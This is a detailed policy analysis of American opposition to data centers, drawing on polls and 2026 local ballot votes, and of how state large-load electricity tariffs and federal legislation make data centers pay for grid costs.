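People object most to data centers close to home. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* cites a national YouGov poll for The Economist that found a similar gap, with 60% opposed to a new data center in their community and 48% saying that building them was bad for the country.

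The level of opposition a poll finds also depends on its answer choices. Gallup listed four answers, none of them neutral, and almost everyone took a side. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) describes a survey in which only 46% opposed a local data center and 26% supported one. The other 28% did neither, presumably because they could give a neutral answer. One of the survey's sponsors was the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally friendly to the industry, but a data center was still the least popular of the ten kinds of development in the survey.

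The Wisconsin and Virginia questions also measure slightly different attitudes. A voter might think that data centers cost the state more than they bring in and still want one in a town that needs the tax revenue. Another might feel uncomfortable about a data center but do nothing to oppose it. So the 70% in Wisconsin and Gallup's 71% are separate findings that happen to be close. The difference between Gallup's 71% in March and the Massachusetts researchers' 65% in August also isn't evidence of a decline. Trends within one pollster's surveys are more reliable, and they all point toward more opposition.

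### Blocked projects and local votes

Many people have acted on the opposition they express in polls. Data Center Watch, which the research firm 10a Labs runs, counted at least 48 blocked or delayed projects in 2025, worth $156 billion, according to Halper and colleagues. The number of local groups fighting data centers doubled in about a year to nearly 400. The $156 billion isn't all lost investment, because a delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer can move a blocked one to a more welcoming community, as Gioino (2026) notes in Fortune. But some very large projects have failed. In April 2026, Prince William County in Virginia gave up on a 1,700-acre campus of up to 37 data centers beside the Manassas battlefield.

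On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), written for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved five full bans, 12 partial bans, three six-month moratoria and seven other measures, and rejected 13 proposals that would have allowed data centers or expressed support for them. Lundry, who ran a tracker on election night, counts 47 measures and 46 wins for the restrictive side, which received 73% of about 260,000 votes.

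These voters weren't a cross-section of the country. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, and some were on the ballot only because residents had collected signatures. But their 73% is close to the 76% of voters in both NBC's and CBS's exit polls who opposed a data center in their community, which makes it less likely that people exaggerate their opposition when polled.

Lundry found that the most specific questions drew the largest majorities. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings for a data center, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. Measures that only created a procedure, such as a public vote on any large development, averaged 51% support. The industry's only win was against one of these procedural measures in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large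 industrial projects. The ballot text didn't include the words "data center."

None of the measures Bonatesta lists was about electricity rates, but voters may still have cared about their bills. Most towns have no say over what a utility charges. They can ban a data center or refuse to rezone land for it, and those were the choices voters had.

### Bills, water, noise, secrecy and AI

How often people mention their bills depends on whether the pollster mentions them first. In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their position in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who cited water and 18% who cited energy. About one in five mentioned concerns about local quality of life, such as traffic. A similar share mentioned economic costs, which included higher utility bills, the cost of living and taxpayers' money. The share who named bills must therefore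 have been smaller, though some who cited energy use may have been thinking about their bills too.

Other pollsters have given people a list of answers. The survey firm Verasight asked 1,000 people in May what they would consider when weighing up a local data center, and let them choose several answers (*What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town*, 2026). Lundry describes two more polls, one from the University of Houston and one by TrueDot.ai, which surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October and was paid for by OpenAI.

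| Poll | What it asked about | How often bills came up |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Why opponents were opposed, in their own words | About 20% named economic costs of any kind |
| TrueDot.ai | What worried voters about data centers | 23% said higher electricity bills, the most common answer |
| Verasight | What people would consider, from a list | 58.8% chose higher energy or water prices |
| Washington Post-Schar School | How data centers affect home energy bills in Virginia | 57% said negatively |
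| University of Houston | What a new local data center would do to Texans' electric bills | 76% expected an increase |

The direct questions probably overstate how much bills matter, because they prompt people to think about them. The open question probably understates it, because people tend to give the first reason or two they think of. Most people probably expect data centers to raise their bills, but this is the main objection for perhaps a fifth or a quarter of opponents.

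In Gallup's data, opposition to a local data center is also more strongly associated with worry about the environment than with worry about energy. This comparison doesn't rely on people's stated reasons for their opposition. Among people who worried about the environment, 78% opposed a local data center, against 52% of those who didn't. For worry about the availability and affordability of energy, the figures were 73% and 65%. Party may account for part of the environmental gap, because Democrats are more likely both to worry about the environment and to oppose data centers.

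Other surveys also suggest that people are concerned about more than electricity prices. In the Massachusetts survey, which also let people answer in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental harm and 15% mentioned quality of life. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) uses separate polling to argue that many Americans care most about how a data center would affect life in their community.

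Resentment of secretive deals is harder to measure. Augusta Free Press' *Virginia residents make it clear where they stand on data centers* cites a poll in which 88% of Virginians said local governments shouldn't keep details of data center projects secret, but few people would tell a pollster they wanted more secrecy. A more useful result comes from TrueDot.ai's survey, in which 28% said their vote was affected by a feeling that "politicians aren't listening," more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. Residents of Wilmington and Ashville, Ohio, used the ballot to overrule their own councils' decisions.

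Fear of AI clearly accounts for some of the opposition. In Verasight's survey, 43.7% of respondents associated a local data center with job losses from AI or automation. But when Gallup asked opponents an open question about their reasons, only 14% cited dislike or distrust of AI and 12% cited its effect on workers, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. Fear of AI also can't easily explain why opposition grew so quickly this year. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed at about 39%.

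### Is the opposition organic?

The Ford School's *Green* (2026) quotes a June interview with Fortune in which Ben Green rejected another theory, that China is fueling the discontent. He said that anyone who doubted the opposition was "real and organic" should go to a town hall and see how upset the residents were. He also argued that a campaign on this scale would take enormous resources, and that if China could change American opinion that much, it would probably do so on something more important than data centers.

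Green is right that foreign accounts can't fill a town hall or collect signatures in Wilmington. Bots are also unlikely to have distorted the Virginia poll, which drew its sample from a voter database and reached 78% of respondents by live phone call. But he is answering the strongest version of the claim, that China created the opposition. A foreign government could instead try to make real anger a little worse, and neither town halls nor polls would reveal that. Someone who believes this happened would need to identify the campaign, show that it reached enough people to matter, and explain why opinion shifted both in Virginia, where people have lived near data centers for years, and in Wisconsin, where the issue was new.

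Americans have certainly tried to influence each other's views on data centers. The Sierra Club, Earthjustice and the NAACP have all joined local fights over them. Campaigns and their allies spent $311 million on ads mentioning AI data centers, most of it on the Democratic side, according to figures from the climate advocacy group Climate Power in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But most campaign advertising runs in the fall, and by then the polls in Wisconsin and Virginia had already turned against data centers.

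### Did opposing data centers help Democrats?

Green predicted in his March essay that voters would reward Democrats who campaigned against data centers. Democrats then won at least 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century, according to *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes several winners who had made data centers an issue, and *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) adds a surprising winner in South Carolina.

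| Race | Democratic winner | Data centers in the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Texas governor | Gina Hinojosa | Called for a halt to new projects until the legislature could pass restrictions |
| Texas Senate | James Talarico | Wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers |
| Ohio Senate | Sherrod Brown | Called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" |
| South Carolina Senate | Annie Andrews | Ran ads against Senator Darlene Graham as "Data Center Darline" |
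| Michigan Senate | Abdul El-Sayed | Tied data centers to the cost of living and backed a local moratorium |
| Georgia governor | Keisha Lance Bottoms | Called for a statewide pause on construction |
| Maine governor | Hannah Pingree | Called for a statewide pause on construction |

The election closest to the pledge's subject was for Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity rates. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025, in special elections where the effect of data centers on bills was a contentious issue. In November they kept those seats and won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996, as Green would have predicted. But Democrats also won the governorship of Georgia, so some people may simply have voted for the party in every race.

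The Democratic landslide is a poor test of any single issue because many things favored Democrats regardless of data centers. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but 90% said the same about government corruption, 89% about the cost of living and 74% about the war.

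Even the 56% may be inflated. TrueDot.ai asked half of its sample how much the candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Just 33% of that half reported any influence. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but TrueDot.ai assigned the two versions at random, so the 24-point gap is good evidence that many voters say an issue mattered simply because someone asked them about it. Only 3% called data centers the most important issue in their vote.

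CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed data centers and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "boosters" on its scorecard of AI policy. Judging whether this hurt them requires knowing the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. Republicans in Congress lean toward supporting data centers on the same scorecard, so most of the losers might have been boosters even if their position had no effect on their races.

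There is also evidence against Green's forecast. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, and that operatives in both parties had told the New York Post the message was performing poorly. But candidates in the hardest races may be more likely to use an aggressive message. Reason suggests that the attack also became less effective because Republicans had turned against data centers too. That fits Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott had halted new grid connections pending an audit before he lost to Hinojosa.

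Climate Power's exit poll found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground districts, whereas neither party had led on the issue in August. The group wants Democrats to keep campaigning on data centers, so evidence from Republicans may be more convincing. In August, a memo from the Republican Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck." Brown later beat Husted by about five points, a margin small enough that the issue could have decided the race.

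Green's forecast did well in that candidates took his side and won, even in states that Republicans had long controlled. It is still unknown whether taking his side won them extra votes. A researcher could find out more by comparing pairs of similar districts where only one of the two Democrats ran on data centers, or by randomly assigning voters to see different ads.

### What a binding pledge could change

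If the pledge were binding and worked well enough to win over every opponent who named an economic cost in Gallup's survey, opposition would fall from 71% to about 57%, assuming those people made up a fifth of opponents. In November's local votes, the restrictive side won its median contest with about 77%, by Lundry's count, and losing a fifth of those voters would have left it with 62%. These are rough estimates, because someone who named water first might also become less opposed if bills stopped rising, and someone who named costs might have other objections.

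Many New Jersey voters support the pledge's principle but don't want a data center in their town. *The majority of N.J. voters don’t want data centers in their towns* (Blackburn, 2026) describes a Stockton University poll in which more than 80% of voters supported state measures that would include requiring large data centers to build their own new sources of electricity. That requirement would be a binding and stricter version of the pledge's first commitment. In the same poll, 56% supported a ban on data centers in their own town, so at least 36% must have supported both the measures and a ban.

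Companies might also get little credit for paying. Loudoun County, Virginia, has cut its property tax rate by 30% over the past decade, helped by data center revenue, but 51% of the county's voters in the Post-Schar poll said data centers were making their tax bills worse. The poll included only 160 interviews there, so the margin of error is about eight points, but even 43% would be a large share who hadn't noticed the benefit or didn't believe in it. An electricity bill that rises less than it otherwise would have is even harder to notice than a tax cut.

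Some ways of keeping the pledge could make neighbors angrier. In Ashville, about 80% of voters rejected the village's deal with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant. Companies might meet less resistance with wind and solar than with gas, according to Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a polling memo for Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy.

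## What have states required data centers to pay?

States have acted mostly through large-load tariffs, which are rates and contract terms for customers above a certain size. Once a utility commission approves one, any data center that wants power from the utility has to accept it. The typical tariff makes a data center pay for most of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses much less. This protects other customers fairly well when a project shrinks or fails, but it does little about rising prices in a regional market.

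Large-load tariffs have spread quickly. CoBank, which lends to rural utilities, cites a national database that lists 53 proposed or approved for 2025. The N.C. Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S.* (2026) counts 65 tariffs and service rules in 33 states as of November 2025. Some were still proposals, so fewer than 33 states probably had binding rules then, though the number has presumably grown since.

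Legislatures have been slower. According to Klaus and MacCarthy, lawmakers in 30 states had filed more than 300 data center bills by February 20, 2026, and 18 of those would have required a separate rate class for large users. Bills to protect ratepayers failed in Georgia and Washington. In 2025, Texas made large users pay the upfront cost of connecting to the grid but rejected separate tariffs for them. California that year only told its commission to assess whether data centers were shifting costs to other customers.

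### The parts of a large-load tariff

The size threshold determines which customers the tariff covers. It lets a utility separate the cost of serving very large customers from everyone else's without burdening an ordinary supermarket or machine shop. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found thresholds from 0.3 to 150 megawatts in 55 tariffs, the American Public Power Association reports. The average threshold has risen since early 2025, according to *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026). A high threshold exempts more factories but also leaves medium-sized data centers on ordinary rates.

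A minimum contract guards against stranded costs by giving the utility more years of guaranteed payments. Among the same 55 tariffs, the median minimum contract length was 12 years for those proposed since 2025 and five years for earlier ones.

The minimum demand charge deals with a data center that stays but uses less power than it reserved. Large customers usually pay an energy charge for each kilowatt-hour and a demand charge based on their highest rate of use, in kilowatts. A customer that needs only half the power it planned for would normally pay half the demand charge, even though the utility's new substation costs the same. The minimum requires the customer to pay for at least a set share of the power it reserved.

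An exit fee covers the payments still due if a company leaves early. But it is worth little if the company has gone bankrupt, so utilities also ask for collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit.

The simplest protection is an upfront payment for connection, which regulators call a contribution in aid of construction. If the data center pays for a substation before the utility builds it, the utility has no construction cost to recover from other customers. Utilities often resist this because they earn a return only on their own investment. Travis Kavulla, a former chairman of Montana's utility commission, writes in American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* that many utilities have asked their commissions to stop customers from supplying the capital.

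### Virginia's rate class

Dominion Energy serves more data centers than any other American utility. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), issued on November 25, created a new rate class, GS-5, for Dominion's largest customers. It does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

GS-5 covers customers that contract for at least 25 megawatts on one contiguous site and have a load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) of at least 75%. Most large data centers run steadily enough to qualify, though a factory that shuts down at night probably doesn't.

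Customers who sign up from 2027 must commit to 14 years, which can include up to four years of gradually increasing demand. They must pay for at least 85% of their contracted demand for transmission and distribution, and at least 60% for generation. These minimums continue if they stay past 14 years, and customers who leave early owe the minimum charges for the rest of the contract.

They must also provide collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, which Dominion can reduce by up to 70% for a company with good credit. Dominion releases one-fourteenth of the collateral each year. A 100-megawatt data center would initially have to provide between $45 million and $150 million.

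The commission lets customers that give three years' notice cut their contracted capacity by 20% at no cost, and by another 30% if someone else takes over that capacity. Customers that Dominion was serving before 2016 are exempt from the minimum charges. The commission hasn't decided what happens to exit fees, so households may not benefit from them.

### A data center that uses 40 of its 100 megawatts

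Suppose a data center contracts for 100 megawatts under GS-5 but uses a constant 40 after the ramp-up period. In *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate average GS-5 prices of $244 a year per kilowatt of demand, 3.36 cents per kilowatt-hour for energy, and 1.49 cents for additional charges. They don't divide the $244 between power lines and power plants, so this example assumes $144 for lines and $100 for plants. It also assumes that these charges would exactly cover Dominion's fixed costs if the data center used all 100 megawatts.

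| Cost per year | Without minimums | With Virginia's minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Demand charge for power lines | $5.8 million | $12.2 million |
| Demand charge for power plants | $4.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Energy and additional charges | $17.0 million | $17.0 million |
| **Data center's total bill** | **$26.8 million** | **$35.2 million** |
| **Fixed costs left for other customers** | **$14.6 million** | **$6.2 million** |

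The fixed costs come to $24.4 million a year. Without minimums, the data center would pay $9.8 million of that, and other customers might have to cover the rest. The minimums add $8.5 million to its bill and reduce the amount left for others by 58%. About two-thirds of the remaining cost is for power plants, because the minimum for generation is only 60%.

Other customers might not have to pay the full $6.2 million. Dominion doesn't generate enough power itself and buys some from the market, so it could probably use a plant's spare output. A half-idle substation beside the data center would be much harder to use.

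The gap could also grow. If the data center gave notice and cut its contract to 80 megawatts, its minimum demand charges would fall from $18.2 million to $14.6 million. Unless Dominion found another use for the capacity, other customers would have to cover $9.8 million a year.

If the company shut the data center after five full years of its contract, it would owe about $164 million for the other nine. By then, Dominion would hold at most $96 million in collateral, or $29 million if it had granted the full 70% reduction. The company would still owe the difference, but might never pay it if it went bankrupt. Companies with good credit are less likely to fail, but the AI business could change a lot over a 14-year contract.

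### How Ohio, Indiana and Oregon compare

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, mostly delivers electricity that its customers buy from other companies, so its tariff focuses on the cost of power lines. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved the tariff on July 9, 2025, after choosing between two settlements.

AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the state's consumer advocate, the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, supported the stricter settlement. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, the Data Center Coalition and a manufacturers' group supported the alternative, according to PUCO (2025). Lucas Fykes, the coalition's energy policy director, was "very disappointed" by the decision, according to WYSU (2025). The Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that the alternative would have shifted more costs onto residential bills.

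In February 2025, Indiana's commission approved a settlement that set a tariff for Indiana Michigan Power. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition joined the settlement, even though its 80% minimum is close to Ohio's 85%. Unlike Ohio's rules, which apply only to data centers, Indiana's cover any sufficiently large customer.

Oregon went further and put the separate class into law. Its 2025 POWER Act requires the state commission to create a class for large computing facilities served by investor-owned utilities, and to allocate to that class the costs of serving those facilities.

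| | Virginia (Dominion) | Ohio (AEP Ohio) | Indiana (Indiana Michigan Power) | Oregon (state law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Steady loads of 25 megawatts or more | Data centers above 25 megawatts | Any load of 70 megawatts at one site, or 150 across several | Computing facilities above 20 megawatts |
| Contract | 14 years, including the ramp-up | Up to 12 years | 12 years, plus a ramp-up of up to five | At least 10 years |
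| Minimum payment | 85% for lines, 60% for generation | 85% of contracted demand | 80% of contracted demand | Commission sets it, based on expected use |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, so Ohio's 85% isn't necessarily stricter than Virginia's 60% for generation. AEP Ohio's minimum doesn't pay for power plants, and a data center there arranges most of its supply separately.

Some data centers buy power at AEP Ohio's default rate, which the utility sets through auctions for a large group of customers. Under an August 2026 order from Ohio's utilities commission, a data center must give notice before it ramps up its use. AEP Ohio will then buy the power for it separately and charge it the entire cost, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026).

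The commission's chair, Jenifer French, said the order built on "the commitments under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge." Regulators have rarely cited the pledge in connection with a binding decision. But Ohio had been tightening its rules since well before March, so the commission might have issued the same order without the pledge.

### What happened to Ohio's queue

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in March 2023 because it couldn't keep up with the requests. By the summer of 2025, 50 customers were asking for a total of 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs of data centers?*.

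The tariff required developers to show they were serious by owning or controlling a specific piece of land, according to the law firm Vorys, and by paying $10,000 to $100,000 for an engineering study, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*. Developers requested studies for only 13 gigawatts at 36 sites. They signed agreements for 5.6 gigawatts after seeing the results and the contract terms, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*, which cites the utility's February 2026 letter to regulators.

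This is good evidence that the tariff screened out speculative projects. Zach Miller, AEP Ohio's director of economic development and data center integration, told E&E News that the rules were meant to separate real projects from "tire kickers." But the 81% drop exaggerates how much demand the tariff removed, because without such a tariff developers can request power at little cost, and they often make several requests for the same project. Some developers may also have moved to other utilities in the PJM market, where they would still compete with Ohio's households for power.

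AEP Ohio expects the remaining projects, together with those contracted before the tariff, to bring about 18 gigawatts of demand online by 2035, WOWO reports. In recent years, peak demand from all the utility's Ohio customers has been between 8 and 10.5 gigawatts.

### Have the tariffs reduced cost shifts?

No study seems to have measured how the tariffs have affected other customers' bills yet. The Berkeley Lab and Brattle research only catalogs the tariffs' terms. The consulting firm E3 (2026) complains that news coverage of rising rates often lacks any quantitative assessment of how the new tariffs allocate costs and risks. Most of the tariffs are too new to assess well. The minimum charges would matter most when a data center has signed a contract, opened and then fallen short of its planned demand, and few have had time to do that.

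Virginia has evidence of the problem its tariff is meant to solve. Dominion calculated its 2024 return on the equipment that serves each group of customers. A low return means that a group paid little relative to the cost of serving it. Customers who will move to the new GS-5 class produced a return of 6.28%, the lowest of any group except outdoor lighting. Their return on transmission equipment was 3.01%, compared with 22.41% for the large customers staying in the older class.

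This seems to weaken the state's 2024 finding that existing rates divided costs fairly, at least for the largest data centers. But the result depends heavily on how Dominion divides the cost of shared equipment, and Virginia uses a different method to set its actual transmission rates. The commission has told Dominion to develop alternatives to its main method for the 2027 rate case. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticizes the delay. The commission's decision also raised a typical household's bill by about $11 a month in 2026.

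On July 31, 2026, the commission changed how Dominion divides transmission costs among its customers. That cut the increase in a typical household's monthly bill to $0.94, from the $2.90 Dominion had requested, Utility Dive reports. The commission also told Dominion to charge new large-load customers upfront for the substations and lines that connect them directly to the grid.

Amazon and Google had asked for these payments to be voluntary, which looks bad because both had promised in March to pay for all the delivery upgrades their data centers require. They may only have wanted a choice between paying upfront and paying through their rates over time. Still, the commission required no more in principle than they had already pledged, and it applied the rule to everyone.

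### Do Virginia's rates cover the full cost?

Kavulla thinks Virginia's minimums are still too low. He now heads policy at Base Power, which sells electricity and home batteries, and he generally favors competition over utility monopolies. He objects first that a payment covering 60% of demand for 14 years doesn't match the full cost and lifespan of a power plant.

He also objects to Dominion's price for generation, which is based on the average cost of all its plants, including old ones that other customers have largely paid off. New plants cost more. Suppose a new plant costs $200 a year per kilowatt and the average rate is $100. A data center that used all 100 of its megawatts would pay $10 million a year for generation, but Dominion would spend $20 million to supply it. The other $10 million would go into the rates that everyone pays. No minimum charge can fix this, because the data center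 is already using all the power it reserved.

Average rates cause the same problem with power lines. Kavulla compares two 500-megawatt data centers, one that needs $1 billion of grid upgrades and one that needs $100 million because it is on an old industrial site. Under a typical take-or-pay contract, both guarantee the utility the same revenue. The first might not cover the cost of its upgrades, and developers have little reason to choose the cheaper site.

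Virginia's July order partly addresses this by basing an upfront payment on the actual cost of the connection, but it covers only the substations and lines that link a data center directly to the grid. The commission said it may later consider charging data centers for upgrades farther away, which are harder to attribute to one customer.

Kavulla's third complaint is that the minimum generation charge can make some data centers pay twice. Virginia lets large customers buy power from other suppliers, but new ones that do so will still owe Dominion the minimum charge. He thinks this protects Dominion from competition more than it protects households. The commission replied that Dominion must plan and build enough generation for these customers because they could come back. That is reasonable if they can return whenever they like, but a customer that gave up the right to return for 14 years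 would have a good case for paying less.

### Regional prices

A tariff at one utility can't set the price of capacity across PJM. Virginia's tariff isn't even designed to recover all of Dominion's own capacity costs, because the commission excluded PJM capacity expenses from the minimum generation charge. If Dominion had to buy capacity for all 100 megawatts in the example at July's auction price, the unused 60 megawatts would cost another $7.1 million a year, and the minimum charge wouldn't recover any of it.

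Ohio's August order has a similar limitation. Buying power separately for a data center keeps the cost of that power out of the default rate, but the added demand can still raise the market price.

Tariffs can help indirectly by removing speculative projects from the demand forecasts that have pushed up PJM's capacity prices. PJM would need to buy less capacity if other utilities' queues shrank as much as AEP Ohio's and it adjusted its forecasts to match. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that such efforts are spreading, but that how utilities make their profits complicates them.

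Data centers could also help by using less power at the busiest times. In its second article on the pledge, the Regulatory Assistance Project cites an estimate that the American grid has 200 to 300 gigawatts of unused capacity for most of the year and falls short during only 10 to 20 peak hours. A data center that could cut its demand during those hours might not need a new power plant. But a minimum charge based on contracted demand gives it little reason to do so, since it pays for most of the capacity anyway. Staff at Pennsylvania's commission tried to address this in their draft model tariff by offering lower minimums to customers who let the utility interrupt their supply.

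The article, by a former Maryland utility commissioner, recommends that states also reward utilities for using the existing grid efficiently, require more disclosure, and make technology companies help households immediately. Minnesota requires data centers to contribute up to $5 million a year to energy efficiency programs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have committed millions to support low-income customers in Indiana. These payments can help people struggling with their bills, but the amounts don't depend on how much a data center has added to those bills.

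### Is a special rate discriminatory?

Utilities generally can't charge similar customers different prices without a good reason. The manufacturers' group that supported the companies' settlement in Ohio has cited this rule in asking the state's Supreme Court to overturn AEP Ohio's tariff. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Energy Group to Appeal Discriminatory PUCO Decision to Ohio Supreme Court* (2025) warns that regulators could use the precedent against factories. In its appeal, the group asks "which type of business is next on the utility's chopping block," according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

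The Ohio commission answered that data centers "pose a different type of risk," according to its order, which EPRI quotes. They are unusually large, many are arriving at once, and they depend on how well one industry does. The state's consumer advocate defended the decision in a March 2026 brief to the court, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

A rule can address the real difference in risk without naming data centers. Virginia defines its class by size and load factor, and Indiana by size alone. These definitions are easier to defend as fair, although they could burden a manufacturer that is much less likely to leave than a data center.

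*Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Ohio should welcome large customers who can adjust their demand, not penalize them. *Data Centers, Energy Demand, and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, from ALEC, a group of mostly conservative state legislators, warns that costly mandates could send data centers to other states. That risk depends on how much developers care about the price of power. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) describes data centers as "relatively price-insensitive," and the 5.6 gigawatts of contracts in Ohio suggest that many will accept strict terms to get connected. If a project leaves because it can't pay for the grid it needs, the state's other customers may be better off.

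### What a commission can't see

Commissions rely on utilities for much of their information about future demand, and a utility that earns a return on new construction has a reason to forecast high demand. Ohio's manufacturers argue that AEP Ohio never gave regulators concrete evidence for its 30-gigawatt figure. The collapse of the queue supports their view that the figure was inflated, but it also supports the utility's case for requiring developers to commit money.

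In March 2026, in a separate case about transmission charges, the commission's staff found that AEP Ohio had overstated demand growth and counted some data centers more than once, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026). The utility accepted corrected numbers. Regulators can catch such mistakes, but only if they have enough staff and data to check.

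Virginia's commission was also skeptical when Dominion asked to set its 2026 and 2027 rates using all the spending it forecast for data centers. The commission allowed only an amount based on service agreements and construction authorizations that customers had signed or were about to sign. If demand grows faster, Dominion can ask to recover the additional cost later. Signed contracts are a much better guide to demand than a list of requests, but a commission still can't know from them whether a company will need the power in ten years.

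### Pennsylvania's tax exemption

Pennsylvania is seeking similar commitments through its tax system. In June 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro announced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards, which require developers to pay the full cost of new generating capacity built for their data centers and also cover environmental and other concerns. Shapiro's administration wants the legislature to make the standards a condition of the state's sales and use tax exemption for data centers, according to Klaus and MacCarthy.

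The sales tax exemption could cost Pennsylvania more than $517 million a year by the 2030–31 fiscal year. A company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $60 million at the state's 6% rate, so losing the exemption would be a serious penalty. As with a contract, the state could enforce the condition without proving that a data center had raised anyone's bill.

The condition wouldn't bind a company willing to pay the tax, however, and it couldn't apply to data centers elsewhere in PJM that raise prices for Pennsylvanians. The state would also be giving companies that signed the pledge a tax break partly for something they have already promised to do. But it would gain the power to check whether they had done it, and to take the money away if they hadn't.

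## Why has Congress not made the pledge law, and what can federal regulators do?

Congress has made part of the pledge law, though the bill that copied the pledge stalled in the Senate. That bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would have told states to consider making data centers pay for their own power plants and lines. The House passed it almost unanimously in September 2026. After the election, Congress passed a much larger bill on energy permits, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on December 3. One of its aims is to make data centers pay more for the transmission grid. Federal regulators can also change wholesale market rules, but states still set household rates.

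### A standard that states could turn down

Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act on June 18. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act (PURPA), a 1978 law, lists standards for electric utilities, and the bill would add a standard for data centers, the 22nd on the list. State commissions must consider each standard but don't have to adopt it.

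Under the committee's version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), a utility's rates should recover from a large data center "the full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve it. That would apply even if the company canceled its contract or stopped buying power. The utility would also have to get a payment or a financial guarantee before building anything.

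As written, this standard is stricter than Virginia's tariff. Incremental cost means the cost of the additional plant or line, not the average cost of everything the utility owns. The data center in the earlier example would pay the full $20 million a year that its generation cost Dominion, instead of the $10 million it paid at average rates.

But a state could reject the standard. Its commission would have one year to start considering it and two years to decide. Cooperatives and city-owned utilities that set their own rates would have to go through the same process.

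The bill exempts a state from even that requirement for any utility that already has a comparable standard. It also exempts the state if its commission has held a proceeding to consider one, or if its legislature has voted on one, even if the vote failed. Virginia, Ohio and Indiana would probably all be exempt for their main data center utilities, so the bill would have had the most effect in states that hadn't yet dealt with the issue.

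The standard would also leave out many data centers. It covers only customers that request or sign a contract after the bill becomes law, and only those with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site. A company with two 90-megawatt data centers in different towns would not be covered. Virginia's threshold, by comparison, is 25 megawatts. Because the standard concerns the cost of upgrades, it wouldn't compensate anyone for higher capacity prices in PJM.

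Congress has a constitutional reason for merely asking states to consider a rule. The Supreme Court upheld PURPA's approach in *FERC v. Mississippi* in 1982, partly because states remained free to reject the standards. Ten years later, in *New York v. United States*, it ruled that Congress can't order states to adopt a federal regulatory program. Congress can still regulate utilities and data centers directly, or give FERC more power, but it can't simply tell a state commission which rates to approve.

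The bill's effect would have depended on how many states adopted its standard. State adoption of PURPA's earlier standards would be a useful guide, but a complete count is hard to find. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way as states adopted large-load tariffs, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026). Allison Clements, a FERC commissioner from 2020 to 2024, said the bill was useful as a sign of bipartisan support for what states were doing, but that its direct effect would be "more limited."

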